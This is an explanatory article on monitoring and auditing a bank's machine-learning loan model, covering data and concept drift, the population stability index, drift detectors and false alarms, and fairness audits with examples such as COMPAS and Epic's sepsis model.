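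A performance review compares the model's predictions with what borrowers later did, which is called outcomes analysis. At a bank, credit-risk analysts normally do this at set intervals. Fair4All Finance's *RM09 Model Monitoring* (2024), a template policy for lenders, lists three principles: discrimination, accuracy and stability. In credit scoring, discrimination means how well a model ranks borrowers who default above those who repay, not unfair treatment.

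| | In-line checks | Statistical monitoring | Performance review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares | One application with fixed rules | A batch of applications with a reference batch | Predictions with repayments |
| Delay | None | Days or weeks | Twelve months or more for the loan model |
| Who usually runs it | Engineers, through software | Engineers on call | Credit-risk analysts |
| Usual response | Block the decision or reroute it | Investigate, and fall back if necessary | Recalibrate, retrain or withdraw the model |

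Many organisations do little runtime monitoring. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a survey of 91 practitioners in 11 countries, cites an earlier finding that most models in production are not monitored, and that teams that do monitor tend to focus on inputs.

### Data drift and concept drift

Watching the inputs can reveal only one of the two main ways in which the world can move away from a model. Let $x$ stand for an applicant's details and $y$ for the outcome, with $y = 1$ for default. The probability of meeting a given kind of applicant with a given outcome is

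$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

Data drift is a change in $P(x)$, the mix of applicants. The bank's move to a price-comparison site would cause it. Concept drift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, the chance that an applicant with given details will default. The closure of the large local employer would cause that.

Data drift does no harm if the model is as accurate for the new applicants as for the old ones, since only the average prediction changes. Concept drift makes at least some correct predictions wrong. The bank can measure $P(x)$ on the day the applications arrive, but $P(y \mid x)$ involves the outcome, so the bank can't measure it until borrowers repay or default.

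### The population stability index

Banks mostly measure data drift with the population stability index (PSI). The analyst sorts people into $B$ bands, by their score or by a single input, and compares the share now in each band, $o_j$, with the share expected from the development data, $e_j$:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{j=1}^{B} (o_j - e_j)\,\ln\frac{o_j}{e_j}$$

Both factors are positive when a share has risen and negative when it has fallen, so no term is negative and increases can't cancel out decreases.

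Suppose the bank approves 80,000 of its 100,000 applicants a year, and the approved borrowers have an average predicted risk of 6%. During development, the analysts split the approved group into four equal bands by predicted risk. The bands now hold 35%, 25%, 22% and 18% of approved borrowers, from riskiest to least risky.

| Predicted default rate in the band | Expected share | Observed share | Contribution to the index |
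|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 25% | 35% | 0.10 × ln 1.40 = 0.034 |
| 6% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 4% | 25% | 22% | −0.03 × ln 0.88 = 0.004 |
| 2% | 25% | 18% | −0.07 × ln 0.72 = 0.023 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.06 |

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 needs no action, so 0.06 would pass. Yet the new mix raises the average predicted risk from 6% to 6.9%, which implies about 750 more defaults a year. This prediction may be correct, but the bank would surely want to know about the increase.

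*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the conventional thresholds for the population stability index to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis, who also coined the index's name. In Lewis's example, a value below 0.10 means the population is similar enough, 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean the model needs rebuilding. Lewis did not derive these numbers from a statistical test or from any stated amount of damage. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) notes that people use them without reference to how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes.

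The biggest problem with fixed cut-offs is that they ignore sample size. If nothing has changed, the PSI multiplied by the sample size approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $B-1$ degrees of freedom. With four bands, the product exceeds 7.8 by chance only 5% of the time. For the roughly 1,500 loans the bank approves in a week, that threshold corresponds to a PSI of 0.005, so a PSI of 0.06 is almost certainly a real change. For 100 loans, it corresponds to 0.078, so 0.06 could easily be chance. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) likewise argues that the critical value should fall as the sample grows and rise with the number of bands.

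Potgieter and colleagues simulated the fixed rule. With 50 borrowers in ten equal bands and no shift, the PSI still reached 0.25, the level for rebuilding, in 23.6% of simulations. With a moderate real shift, it reached 0.25 in 54.6% of simulations with 50 borrowers but only 0.03% with 500. They count the 0.03% as a failure to detect the shift, which seems a little harsh. They had set the shift's true PSI at 0.1, and under Lewis's rule, that level warrants an investigation, not a new model. The false alarms in small portfolios are a stronger objection to the rule.

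Their alternative starts from the largest change the bank will tolerate in any band's share, and sets the alarm level according to the sample size. Unlike a PSI of 0.1, this tolerance can be related to loan losses. The overall default rate can change by no more than the tolerance times the sum of the bands' default rates. If the bank tolerated 5 percentage points per band, a change of mix could move the default rate by at most 0.05 × 24%, or 1.2 points. The shares in the example moved by 10 points in one band and 7 in another, so they would exceed the limit despite their low PSI.

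The index also rises for changes that don't affect the model's accuracy, or even improve it, such as when the bank attracts more of the applicants the model predicts best. Taplin and Hunt (2019) proposed an alternative measure of stability in *The Population Accuracy Index*.

### When default rates double within every band

The opposite failure is more dangerous. Suppose a recession leaves the shares at 25% each but doubles the default rate in every band, to 24%, 12%, 8% and 4%. Each logarithm in the formula is ln 1, so the PSI is zero. The model predicts 4,800 defaults among the year's 80,000 loans, but 9,600 borrowers default.

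If applicants have become riskier but their details look the same as before, no index computed from those details can detect the change.

Some performance measures would also miss the problem. The AUC, which measures how well the model ranks borrowers, goes from 0.68 to 0.69 when calculated from the four bands, because the risky bands are still riskier than the safe ones. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) warns lenders about this because they use the probabilities to set prices as well as to decide approvals. A review therefore has to compare predicted and actual default rates in each band, and not rely on a ranking measure alone.

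### Models during the pandemic, and models that age

The Covid-19 pandemic brought both kinds of drift at once. In August 2020, the Bank of England surveyed 26 banks that together held about 88% of UK bank assets. About 35% reported that the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse (Bank of England, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models*, 2021). In *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020) attribute this to rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance (lenders letting borrowers postpone payments), which also required banks to recalibrate their traditional models. The survey distinguished only small effects from large ones, so it does not show how wrong the predictions became. Forbearance also makes the outcome harder to interpret, because a bank may record a borrower on a payment holiday as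 up to date even if that borrower has lost all income.

Models can also deteriorate without such a shock. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, trained four types of model on each of 32 datasets, covering weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. They simulated thousands of deployments, each with a model trained on one year of data and tested on data from a random later date. They kept only models that predicted well at first, and left out datasets with sudden jumps in the outcome. Even so, errors grew with the model's age in 91% of the 128 pairs of model and dataset. Some models got worse gradually, while others stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly. On one dataset, a neural network broke down after a good first year while a linear model trained on the same data remained accurate.

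Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon that drift can trigger but not fully explain. The experiment does not quite establish this, because the relation between inputs and outcome can change slowly even when the outcome has no sudden jumps. Ordinary concept drift may therefore account for much of the decline, with some models more sensitive to it than others. The 91% is also not a failure rate for models in general, since 26 of the 32 datasets come from 15 airports and 11 companies' shares, and none concerns loan defaults. Because models can age differently on the same data, the bank could train each candidate before launch on loans from several years ago, score the loans of each later year, and see which stays accurate longest.

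### Late, missing and altered outcomes

Vela and colleagues could measure errors at any date because they already had the outcomes. The bank must wait twelve months for outcomes, so it can only measure errors for applicants from at least a year ago.

Analysts can detect a problem sooner by looking at early arrears. The bank makes about 6,700 loans a month, and if the 6% prediction is right, about 400 of them will default. If a quarter of defaults normally occur within six months of the loan, the analysts should see about 100 by then, give or take 10 or so. If they see 200, they can conclude that something is wrong without waiting another six months. This assumes that defaults still follow their usual timing, which payment holidays would disrupt. A recession would also show up sooner in older loans, because it affects everyone who is still repaying, but a problem limited to applicants from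 the price-comparison site would not.

The effect of missing outcomes for refused applicants depends on how selective the lender is. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses unusually good data from Monedo, an online lender that historically accepted 20–40% of applicants but had also approved some loans at random. The random loans showed how well a model worked across all applicants, and Kozodoi and colleagues then tried to estimate this without them. When they used only the normally accepted borrowers, their estimate of the AUC was typically off by 0.123, a very large error. Giving more weight to accepted borrowers who resembled the whole applicant population did not help (0.128), because weighting cannot add the kinds of people the lender always refused.

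Their own method reduced the error to 0.011. It assigns each refused applicant a provisional probability of default, for example from the current model, and uses these probabilities to draw outcomes at random. It then measures performance on accepted and refused applicants together and averages the results over many draws. The model that supplies the probabilities may be wrong, but in simulations the method beat ignoring refused applicants even when the researchers had badly corrupted the probabilities. The gain was largest for lenders that accept few people, so a bank that approves 80% should expect a smaller one.

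The surest remedy, and the one that made the study possible, is to approve a small random sample of the applicants the model would refuse. If approved borrowers have an average risk of 6% and all applicants an average of 10%, then the refused fifth must average 26%. If the bank lends to 400 of them, chosen by lottery, it should expect about 104 defaults, and the observed rate will usually fall within about 4 percentage points of the true one. That is precise enough to tell 26% from 35%, but not from 28%. The bank will lose money on bad loans, and it has a duty to keep the loans small because it expects these borrowers to have trouble repaying. The sample also has to be random. If loan officers pick the 400 applicants they find most convincing, the default rate may not match that of refused applicants as a whole.

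The bank's decisions also alter the outcomes it later uses to judge the model. If it charges more interest to borrowers the model rates as high-risk, their payments become harder to meet, and some default who would otherwise have repaid. The prediction then looks accurate partly because the bank acted on it. If the bank gives these borrowers smaller loans instead, fewer default and the model looks too pessimistic. To separate these effects from the model's accuracy, analysts need a record of the terms each borrower got and each time staff overrode the model. Ideally, the bank would also give standard terms to a small random group of borrowers for comparison.

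### Estimating performance without outcomes

Several methods try to estimate current performance before outcomes arrive. One is importance weighting, which takes old loans with known outcomes and gives more weight to those whose borrowers resemble today's applicants. In the PSI example, the riskiest band grew from 25% to 35% of borrowers, so each old loan in that band gets a weight of 35/25, or 1.4. Weighting all four bands this way gives an estimated default rate of 6.9%.

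This is a good estimate if the default rate within each band has stayed the same. If the rates have doubled, the true figure is 13.9%, but the estimate is still 6.9%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes an unchanged $P(y \mid x)$ as a common assumption of performance estimation methods.

Other methods estimate error rates from the model's own confidence. If the model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 10% risk, the analyst expects about 100 defaults, and can work out expected error rates in the same way. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) presents one such tool, MOVAL, designed mainly for medical images taken under varying conditions. According to the paper, MOVAL can inform safe deployment but not guarantee it. For the loan model, the method depends on a 10% prediction still meaning a 10% risk, and concept drift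 changes that relationship. The bank can therefore use these estimates to judge whether a known change in the mix of applicants matters, but not to find out whether a recession has made its probabilities wrong.

### How well drift detectors work

Detection is less reliable than one might hope, even for changes in the inputs. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran the best-known comparison of detectors in *Failing Loudly*. They altered test images from two standard collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs, in ways such as adding noise, rotating the images or removing most examples of one class. They also varied the strength of the change, the number of images affected and the number the detector could examine, from 10 to 10,000.

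The best method ran the images through the existing classifier and compared the output probabilities with those for the original images, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Its detection rate, averaged over all the changes, was 47% with 100 images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. It detected 82% of large changes with only 100 images, but just 54% of small ones with 10,000. This is encouraging for the bank because it already stores its model's outputs, which are often better for detecting changes than hundreds of raw inputs.

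Some of the shifts that the detectors found were harmless. One was in the original digits collection, whose training and test images should have been split at random. The sixes were drawn slightly differently in the two sets, but this didn't affect the classifier's accuracy. To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second model to distinguish new images from old, picked out those it was most sure were new, and checked the classifier against the correct labels for these. They needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. This method suits images much better than loans, because a person can label an image in a second, while a lender has to wait to learn whether a new borrower will default.

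Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, using a model that looks for 14 conditions. When Covid-19 arrived, the model's average AUC hardly changed, but a detector that compared both images and model outputs raised an alarm after some delay. Kore and colleagues argue that hospitals should track the data as well as performance, since drift can signal that it is time to pay for new labels. The stable AUC does not show that the alarm was false. The study's labels came from software that searched radiologists' reports for the same 14 conditions, which did not include Covid-19. The AUC therefore shows that the model could still find those conditions, but not how well it served patients with Covid-19.

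Kore and colleagues also simulated changes in patient demographics. With samples of 500 images, no number of added male patients triggered their detector. With samples of 4,000, added men triggered it once they made up 40% of the sample. The detector was much more sensitive to younger patients than older ones. Adding 5% of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger it, compared with 30% for patients over 65. The bank would need about two weeks to collect 4,000 applications, and would have to test its detector separately for each group it cares about. In another simulation, overall performance measures changed by less than 3% while results for individual conditions changed more, which is a reason to review the loan model by region, sales channel and type of borrower.

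More recent detectors try to raise an alarm only when a shift does damage. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) compares several versions of a model that agree on familiar cases. If they disagree on new ones, the predictions have probably become unreliable. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to a new type of model for tables, which learns from millions of artificial datasets and can then make predictions from a company's records without further training. The method briefly retrains the last part of the model to give different predictions on the new cases while staying correct on some old ones. These aims conflict on familiar data. If the model can easily achieve both, the new cases are probably unlike the old, and the method raises an alarm.

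They compared it with 15 existing detectors on 14 datasets, and counted a shift as harmful if it reduced accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. The better of two versions caught at least 99% of cases in six of the seven harmful shifts. The harmless shifts were more difficult. In the credit-default data, where accuracy fell by 2.8 points, nine of the 15 existing detectors raised an alarm at least 99% of the time. The new method raised one 24% of the time with one underlying model and 100% with the other. The 4.8-point threshold reflects the amount of data in the study, and a bank that got another 2,800 of its 100,000 applications wrong might well want an alarm, even though the study would count that shift as harmless.

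The 2026 paper also explains why no detector of this kind can be perfect. The damage from a shift depends only on how many more cases fall where the model makes mistakes, but a monitor that uses only the inputs also reacts to changes elsewhere. The method does not cover concept drift.

### False alarms

A bank that tests many inputs will get alarms even when nothing changes. If it tests 200 inputs every week at the 1% level, each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, so the bank should expect two false alarms a week, or about a hundred a year. If the inputs are related, the alarms will tend to cluster, but the average will be the same.

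The usual correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each feature is then tested at 0.005%, and the chance of any false alarm in a given week falls to 1% at most. The correction also makes each test less sensitive, because a change in a feature's average would have to reach about 4.1 standard errors to set off the alarm, instead of 2.6.

*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured false alarms by drawing 30 daily batches from an unchanging US census dataset and running five detectors on each. Averaged over repeated runs, the PSI with an alarm level of 0.2 gave false alarms on all 30 days when the batches held 50 people, on 12 days with 150, on 1.6 days with 200 and on none with 300 or more. The bank receives about 270 applications a day, so a daily PSI for the whole bank would give few false alarms, while one for a single small branch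 would give them constantly.

Singh recommends the KS test as a default for small and medium batches, but the figures for it are harder to interpret. Even a single test at the 5% level should give 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, but Singh reports between 0 and 0.4. Singh also says that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, yet the paper's detailed results are identical with and without it. The PSI result is more convincing because it agrees with Potgieter and colleagues' simulations.

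False alarms do harm because people stop responding to alerts. In *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, one engineer describes colleagues as "getting bombed with these alerts", and others dreaded their on-call shifts. Teams silenced alerts and risked missing a real drop in performance. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, attributes part of this alert fatigue to how people choose thresholds when they first set up monitoring.

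The bank could avoid most of it by setting fewer alerts. An attribution from the development stage would show which of the 200 features the model relies on. The engineers could set alerts on those and on the score, and record the rest for later inspection. A more thorough solution is to alert when the model's performance gets worse, instead of whenever its inputs or scores change. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) proposes a monitor that alerts only when the model's average loss (a measure of its errors) rises too far above its normal level, with a fixed limit on the probability of a false alarm.

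### After an alert

Analysts should first check whether an alert reflects a real change in the world or only a change in the data feed. A renamed column or a change of units can produce the same alert as a new kind of customer, and is far easier to fix. If the feed is sound, the analysts can check which inputs changed, where the unusual applicants came from and whether early arrears among them are high.

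In the meantime the bank has to keep making decisions, so it needs a fallback, such as an earlier version of the model, a simple rule or human judgement. Each has drawbacks. If a loan officer needs 20 minutes for each application, 270 a day would occupy about twelve officers full time. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* reports that frequent false alarms lead teams to maintain many old models and simple rules, and that accuracy drops whenever they switch to one unnecessarily. An earlier version is a sensible fallback if the current one has a bug, but it offers little protection against concept drift because it learned from even older loans.

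If the model still ranks borrowers correctly but its probabilities are too low, the bank can recalibrate it. In the example where every default rate doubled, adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to each raw score $F(x)$ doubles the odds of default. The four bands' predictions rise from 12%, 6%, 4% and 2% to 21.4%, 11.3%, 7.7% and 3.9%. These are close to the true rates of 24%, 12%, 8% and 4%, though still too low for the riskiest borrowers. Because the correction is a single number, a few hundred early defaults are enough to estimate it. After recalibrating, the bank will refuse more people unless it also moves the cut-off.

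Recalibration of this kind cannot repair a wrong ranking. If long service in one job no longer makes someone a safe borrower, the bank has to retrain the model on many loans from after the change, and it won't know the outcomes of enough of them for at least a year. Retraining immediately on the latest completed loans would mostly teach the model the old pattern again. Vela and colleagues add that automatic retraining can itself fail, for instance when a model loses what it learned earlier, and that industries such as healthcare have mostly avoided it for that reason.

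The remaining options are to withdraw the model or restrict it to the applicants for whom it still works. Kore and colleagues call for institutions to have guidance on what to do after detecting drift. For the bank, this means deciding in advance who may switch the model off and at what level of error. An on-call engineer can send applications to a fallback for a few hours, but stopping the model for months is a business decision for someone more senior, and the monitoring is of little use if that person has never agreed to make that decision.

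## Auditing a model from its outputs

A loan model that passes all the monitoring team's checks can still treat some applicants badly. In an output-based audit, an independent auditor looks for such problems in the model's outputs, without having to understand its several hundred decision trees. People disagree about whether outputs alone are enough for an audit.

### Past decisions and invented applications

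An auditor can either analyse decisions that the bank has already made or invent applications and run the model on them.

To analyse past decisions, an auditor needs a log of every application, including the refused ones, with the inputs, score, decision and model version. To compare groups of applicants, the auditor also has to know or estimate who belongs to which group. Measuring accuracy requires outcomes as well, which are available only later and only for approved applicants. The results describe real applicants in their actual proportions, but two groups of applicants differ in many ways at once, so the auditor can't tell from a gap in their approval rates what caused it.

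An auditor who invents applications can control how they differ. A paired test compares applications that are identical except for one trait. Economists used similar methods on human decision-makers long before anyone tried them on models. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent almost 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago and assigned the names at random. CVs with typically white names got a callback 9.7% of the time, compared with 6.5% for typically Black names.

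A model is easier to test than an employer, because the auditor can submit the same application twice with only one field changed. The loan model doesn't receive the applicant's ethnicity, so the auditor has to change a field that might be a proxy for it, such as postcode.

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 real applications through the model twice, once with a postcode from a mostly white area and once with a postcode from a mostly Black area. The decision is the same in 950 pairs. In 40 pairs the model approves only the version with the postcode from the white area, and in 10 it approves only the version with the postcode from the Black area. If neither postcode had an advantage, the 50 mixed pairs would split about 25 to 25, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so a split of 40 to 10 is very unlikely to be chance. Switching to the postcode from the white area raises the approval rate by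 3 percentage points. To detect a gap that small between two separate groups of applicants, with approval rates of 60% and 57%, the auditor would need about 4,200 people in each group.

Paired tests are limited because they change one thing at a time. Real groups may differ in postcode, type of job and length of credit history together, and boosted trees can combine these in ways that no single change reveals. Outsiders also can't easily run such tests on a lender, because the lender will look up a credit file and an invented person doesn't have one.

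### Estimating who belongs to which group

Outside mortgage lending, US lenders usually don't record an applicant's race or sex, so auditors have to estimate them. The law firm Relman Colfax acted as independent monitor of Upstart, an online lending platform, and its *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) describes the usual methods. In Upstart's data, sex was estimated from first names, with an 80% cut-off for assigning one, and race was estimated from surnames and addresses together.

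The method for estimating race is called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. In a simplified case with two groups, 40% of the people with an applicant's surname might be Black and 60% white, and a Black American might be three times as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The surname gives odds of 40 to 60 that the applicant is Black, and the address triples them to 120 to 60, which is a probability of 67%. The analysis then counts this person as 0.67 of a Black applicant and 0.33 of a white one.

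This can make a real disparity look much smaller. If the model approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants whatever their name or address, the true gap is 15 points. But if half the applicants have an 80% probability of being Black and the other half have a 20% probability, the weighted approval rates are 55.2% and 49.8%, a gap of about 5 points. The estimate would be right if approval depended only on neighbourhood, so an auditor can't correct it without knowing something about what the model's approvals depend on. Relman Colfax did not test for disparities affecting American Indian or multiracial applicants because the estimates for those groups were too unreliable.

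### The approval ratio and the four-fifths rule

The simplest measure of disparity is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's. The bank approves 80% of all applicants, but it may well approve a smaller share of those who come from the price-comparison site. If it approves 60% of the white applicants from the site and 45% of the Black applicants, the ratio is 45/60, or 0.75.

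Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The rule comes from employment, where four federal agencies adopted it in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. An employer whose hiring test falls below 0.8 is expected to show that the test measures something the job requires. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* recounts the history of the guidelines.

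The guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that they are unconstitutional because they press employers to discriminate by race. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind parts of them in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has sent its proposal to the White House for review.

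A lender with high approval rates can pass the ratio test even if it refuses one group far more often than another. If the bank approved 84% of one group and 68% of another, the ratio would be 0.81 and the bank would pass, even though it refused the second group twice as often. Relman Colfax used a stricter limit of 0.90 for Upstart, arguing that a lender can build alternative models and measure their effects fairly easily, whereas an employer can't be so sure that a different hiring test would work.

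Relman Colfax also required the gap to be statistically significant. Neither condition is much use alone. For example, with 20,000 applicants in each group, a difference between 60% and 59% is statistically significant, but the ratio is 0.98, and few people would think that gap justifies rebuilding a model.

Interest rates need a different measure, because they are not yes-or-no decisions. The standardized mean difference divides the gap between two groups' average rates by the standard deviation of everyone's rates. If Black borrowers pay 14.5% on average, white borrowers pay 12.5%, and the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, the result is 0.4. Relman Colfax investigated any result above 0.3.

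### Disparate impact in US lending law

US law has recognised two kinds of discrimination in lending. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait or a close stand-in for it. Disparate impact means that a neutral policy harms one group more than others and either serves no legitimate business need or could be replaced by a less harmful policy that meets that need equally well. A disparate-impact claim usually starts with a low approval ratio.

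The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, implemented through Regulation B, covers consumer loans like the bank's. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces the regulation's disparate-impact wording, the "effects test", to 1977. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed that wording in a final rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that the agency had never before taken the position that the Act does not cover disparate impact, and that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Berry's (2026) *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* reports that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing such claims in August.

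Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and some states have their own rules. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) therefore predicts that the rule will most affect areas such as credit cards, car finance and unsecured personal loans. For the bank, a ratio of 0.75 no longer carries much risk from federal regulators, but it could still cause legal problems in a state such as New Jersey.

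Both positions are being challenged in court. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the CFPB's changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's rule (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

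Like the Justice Department, the mortgage bankers argue that liability for unequal results pushes companies towards race-conscious decisions. Critics of the new federal rule worry instead that lenders can now discriminate as long as nobody proves intent. Brad Lipton, a former CFPB official, calls the rule an "open invitation" to do so in Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*. Intent is especially hard to prove with a machine-learning model, which can pick up a discriminatory pattern in training that nobody asked for.

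A lender that only wants to avoid disparate treatment still has a reason to compute the ratio, because a large gap can lead it to an input that acts as a proxy for race. Ogletree Deakins similarly argues that adverse-impact analysis is a statistical method, whatever legal theory employers use it for.

### How many cases an audit needs

Small audits miss real gaps. If two groups have true approval rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of cases the auditor needs from each is about

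$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the audit's power, the chance of detecting the gap if it exists, at 80%. The auditor needs about 1,530 cases per group to tell 60% from 55%, but only about 170 per group to tell 60% from 45%.

But 170 cases are only enough to show that a gap exists, and determining whether the ratio is below 0.8 can take many more. With 200 applicants in each group and observed rates of 60% and 45%, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.62 to 0.91, so the bank's true ratio could be well below 0.8 or well above it. At the same rates, the upper end of the interval falls just below 0.8 with about 2,000 applicants per group. An auditor who also wants results by region or for older Black women needs that many in every subgroup.

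Rare failures are even harder to detect. An auditor might check 300 randomly chosen past decisions against the bank's lending policy and find no mistakes. If the model made mistakes at a rate $r$, the chance of 300 clean results would be $(1-r)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $r$ is about 1%. This gives the rule of three: after $n$ clean tests, the failure rate is probably below $3/n$. For a bank with 100,000 applications a year, a rate just below 1% would still mean almost 1,000 bad decisions. To show that the model probably makes fewer than 10 a year, the auditor would need 30,000 clean tests.

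The rule also assumes that the auditor samples at random and recognises mistakes. Suppose the model gets every applicant with foreign income wrong, and 500 of the 100,000 applicants have foreign income. A random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing none of them. An auditor who suspected the problem could find it with a handful of invented applications, but couldn't use these hand-picked cases to estimate the overall failure rate.

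### Equal calibration and equal error rates

Approval rates don't reflect which applicants would have repaid. Two other standards do, and each sounds like a minimum requirement for fairness. Equal calibration means that applicants with the same predicted risk default at the same rate in every group. Equal error rates mean that, in every group, the model refuses the same share of applicants who would have repaid and approves the same share of those who would not.

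A model usually can't meet both. Suppose 2,000 white and 2,000 Black applicants come from the price-comparison site, and the model approves 60% of the white applicants and 45% of the Black applicants. To keep the numbers simple, assume it gives everyone a risk of either 5% or 20%, and that these risks are exactly right in both groups. It approves applicants with a 5% risk and refuses those with a 20% risk.

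| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 1,200 | 900 |
| Approved, and default | 60 (5%) | 45 (5%) |
| Refused | 800 | 1,100 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 640 (80%) | 880 (80%) |
| All who would repay | 1,780 | 1,735 |
| Share of these that the bank refuses | 36% | 51% |

The model is perfectly calibrated, yet among applicants who would have repaid, it refuses 51% of Black applicants and 36% of white applicants. The bank could lower the 51% to 36% by approving about 320 of the refused Black applicants at random. But then about 9% of its approved Black borrowers would default, compared with 5% of its white borrowers, and the bank would be using race to make decisions, which is disparate treatment.

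Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that the conflict follows from a simple identity. Let $p$ be a group's default rate, $v$ the share of its refused applicants who would have defaulted, and $t$ the share of its would-be defaulters whom the model refuses. The share of good applicants refused is then

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot t$$

If $v$ and $t$ are the same for two groups but $p$ differs, the result must differ too, unless the model refuses no good applicants. In the example, $p$ is 11% for white applicants and 13.25% for Black applicants, so even a modest difference in default rates is enough. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a more general version in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

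The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, the reoffending score. ProPublica reported in 2016 that among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had marked 45% of Black defendants as higher risk but only 23% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that its scores meant the same thing for both races. Both statements could be true, and more data would not have settled which standard the courts should use. In the bank's case, an auditor also can't fill in the bottom half of the table without something like the random sample of approvals described earlier.

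### A health score that predicted cost

A model can also be calibrated for the wrong outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial score that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically. The researchers had the scores, medical records and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

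The model predicted cost, and at any given score, Black and white patients went on to cost about the same amount. An auditor who compared predictions with outcomes in the usual way would therefore have found nothing wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients' health instead. At the score needed for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients (4.8 against 3.8). If equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify, the Black share of those enrolled would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

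The reason was that about $1,800 less a year was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A model that predicts cost accurately therefore rates Black patients as healthier than they are. The researchers worked with the manufacturer, which confirmed the problem in a national dataset of 3.7 million patients. Changing the model to predict a mixture of health and cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given risk score by 84%.

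The researchers could find the disparity from the scores and medical records alone. To explain and fix it, they also needed to know what the manufacturer had trained the model to predict, and they trained their own versions with other targets. For the loan model, this suggests that an auditor should choose at least one outcome that the bank did not use, such as default within two years.

### Epic's sepsis model

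Sometimes a model is less accurate than its developer reports. Epic, which supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals, also supplies a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic's own documents gave the model an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The researchers could test it without seeing inside it because the hospital had the model's scores and knew which patients had developed sepsis.

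At an alert level within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model flagged just 183 patients with sepsis, or 7% of the cases, who had not received timely antibiotics. This is perhaps the most useful figure, because a model could have a respectable AUC while mostly identifying patients whom doctors were already treating.

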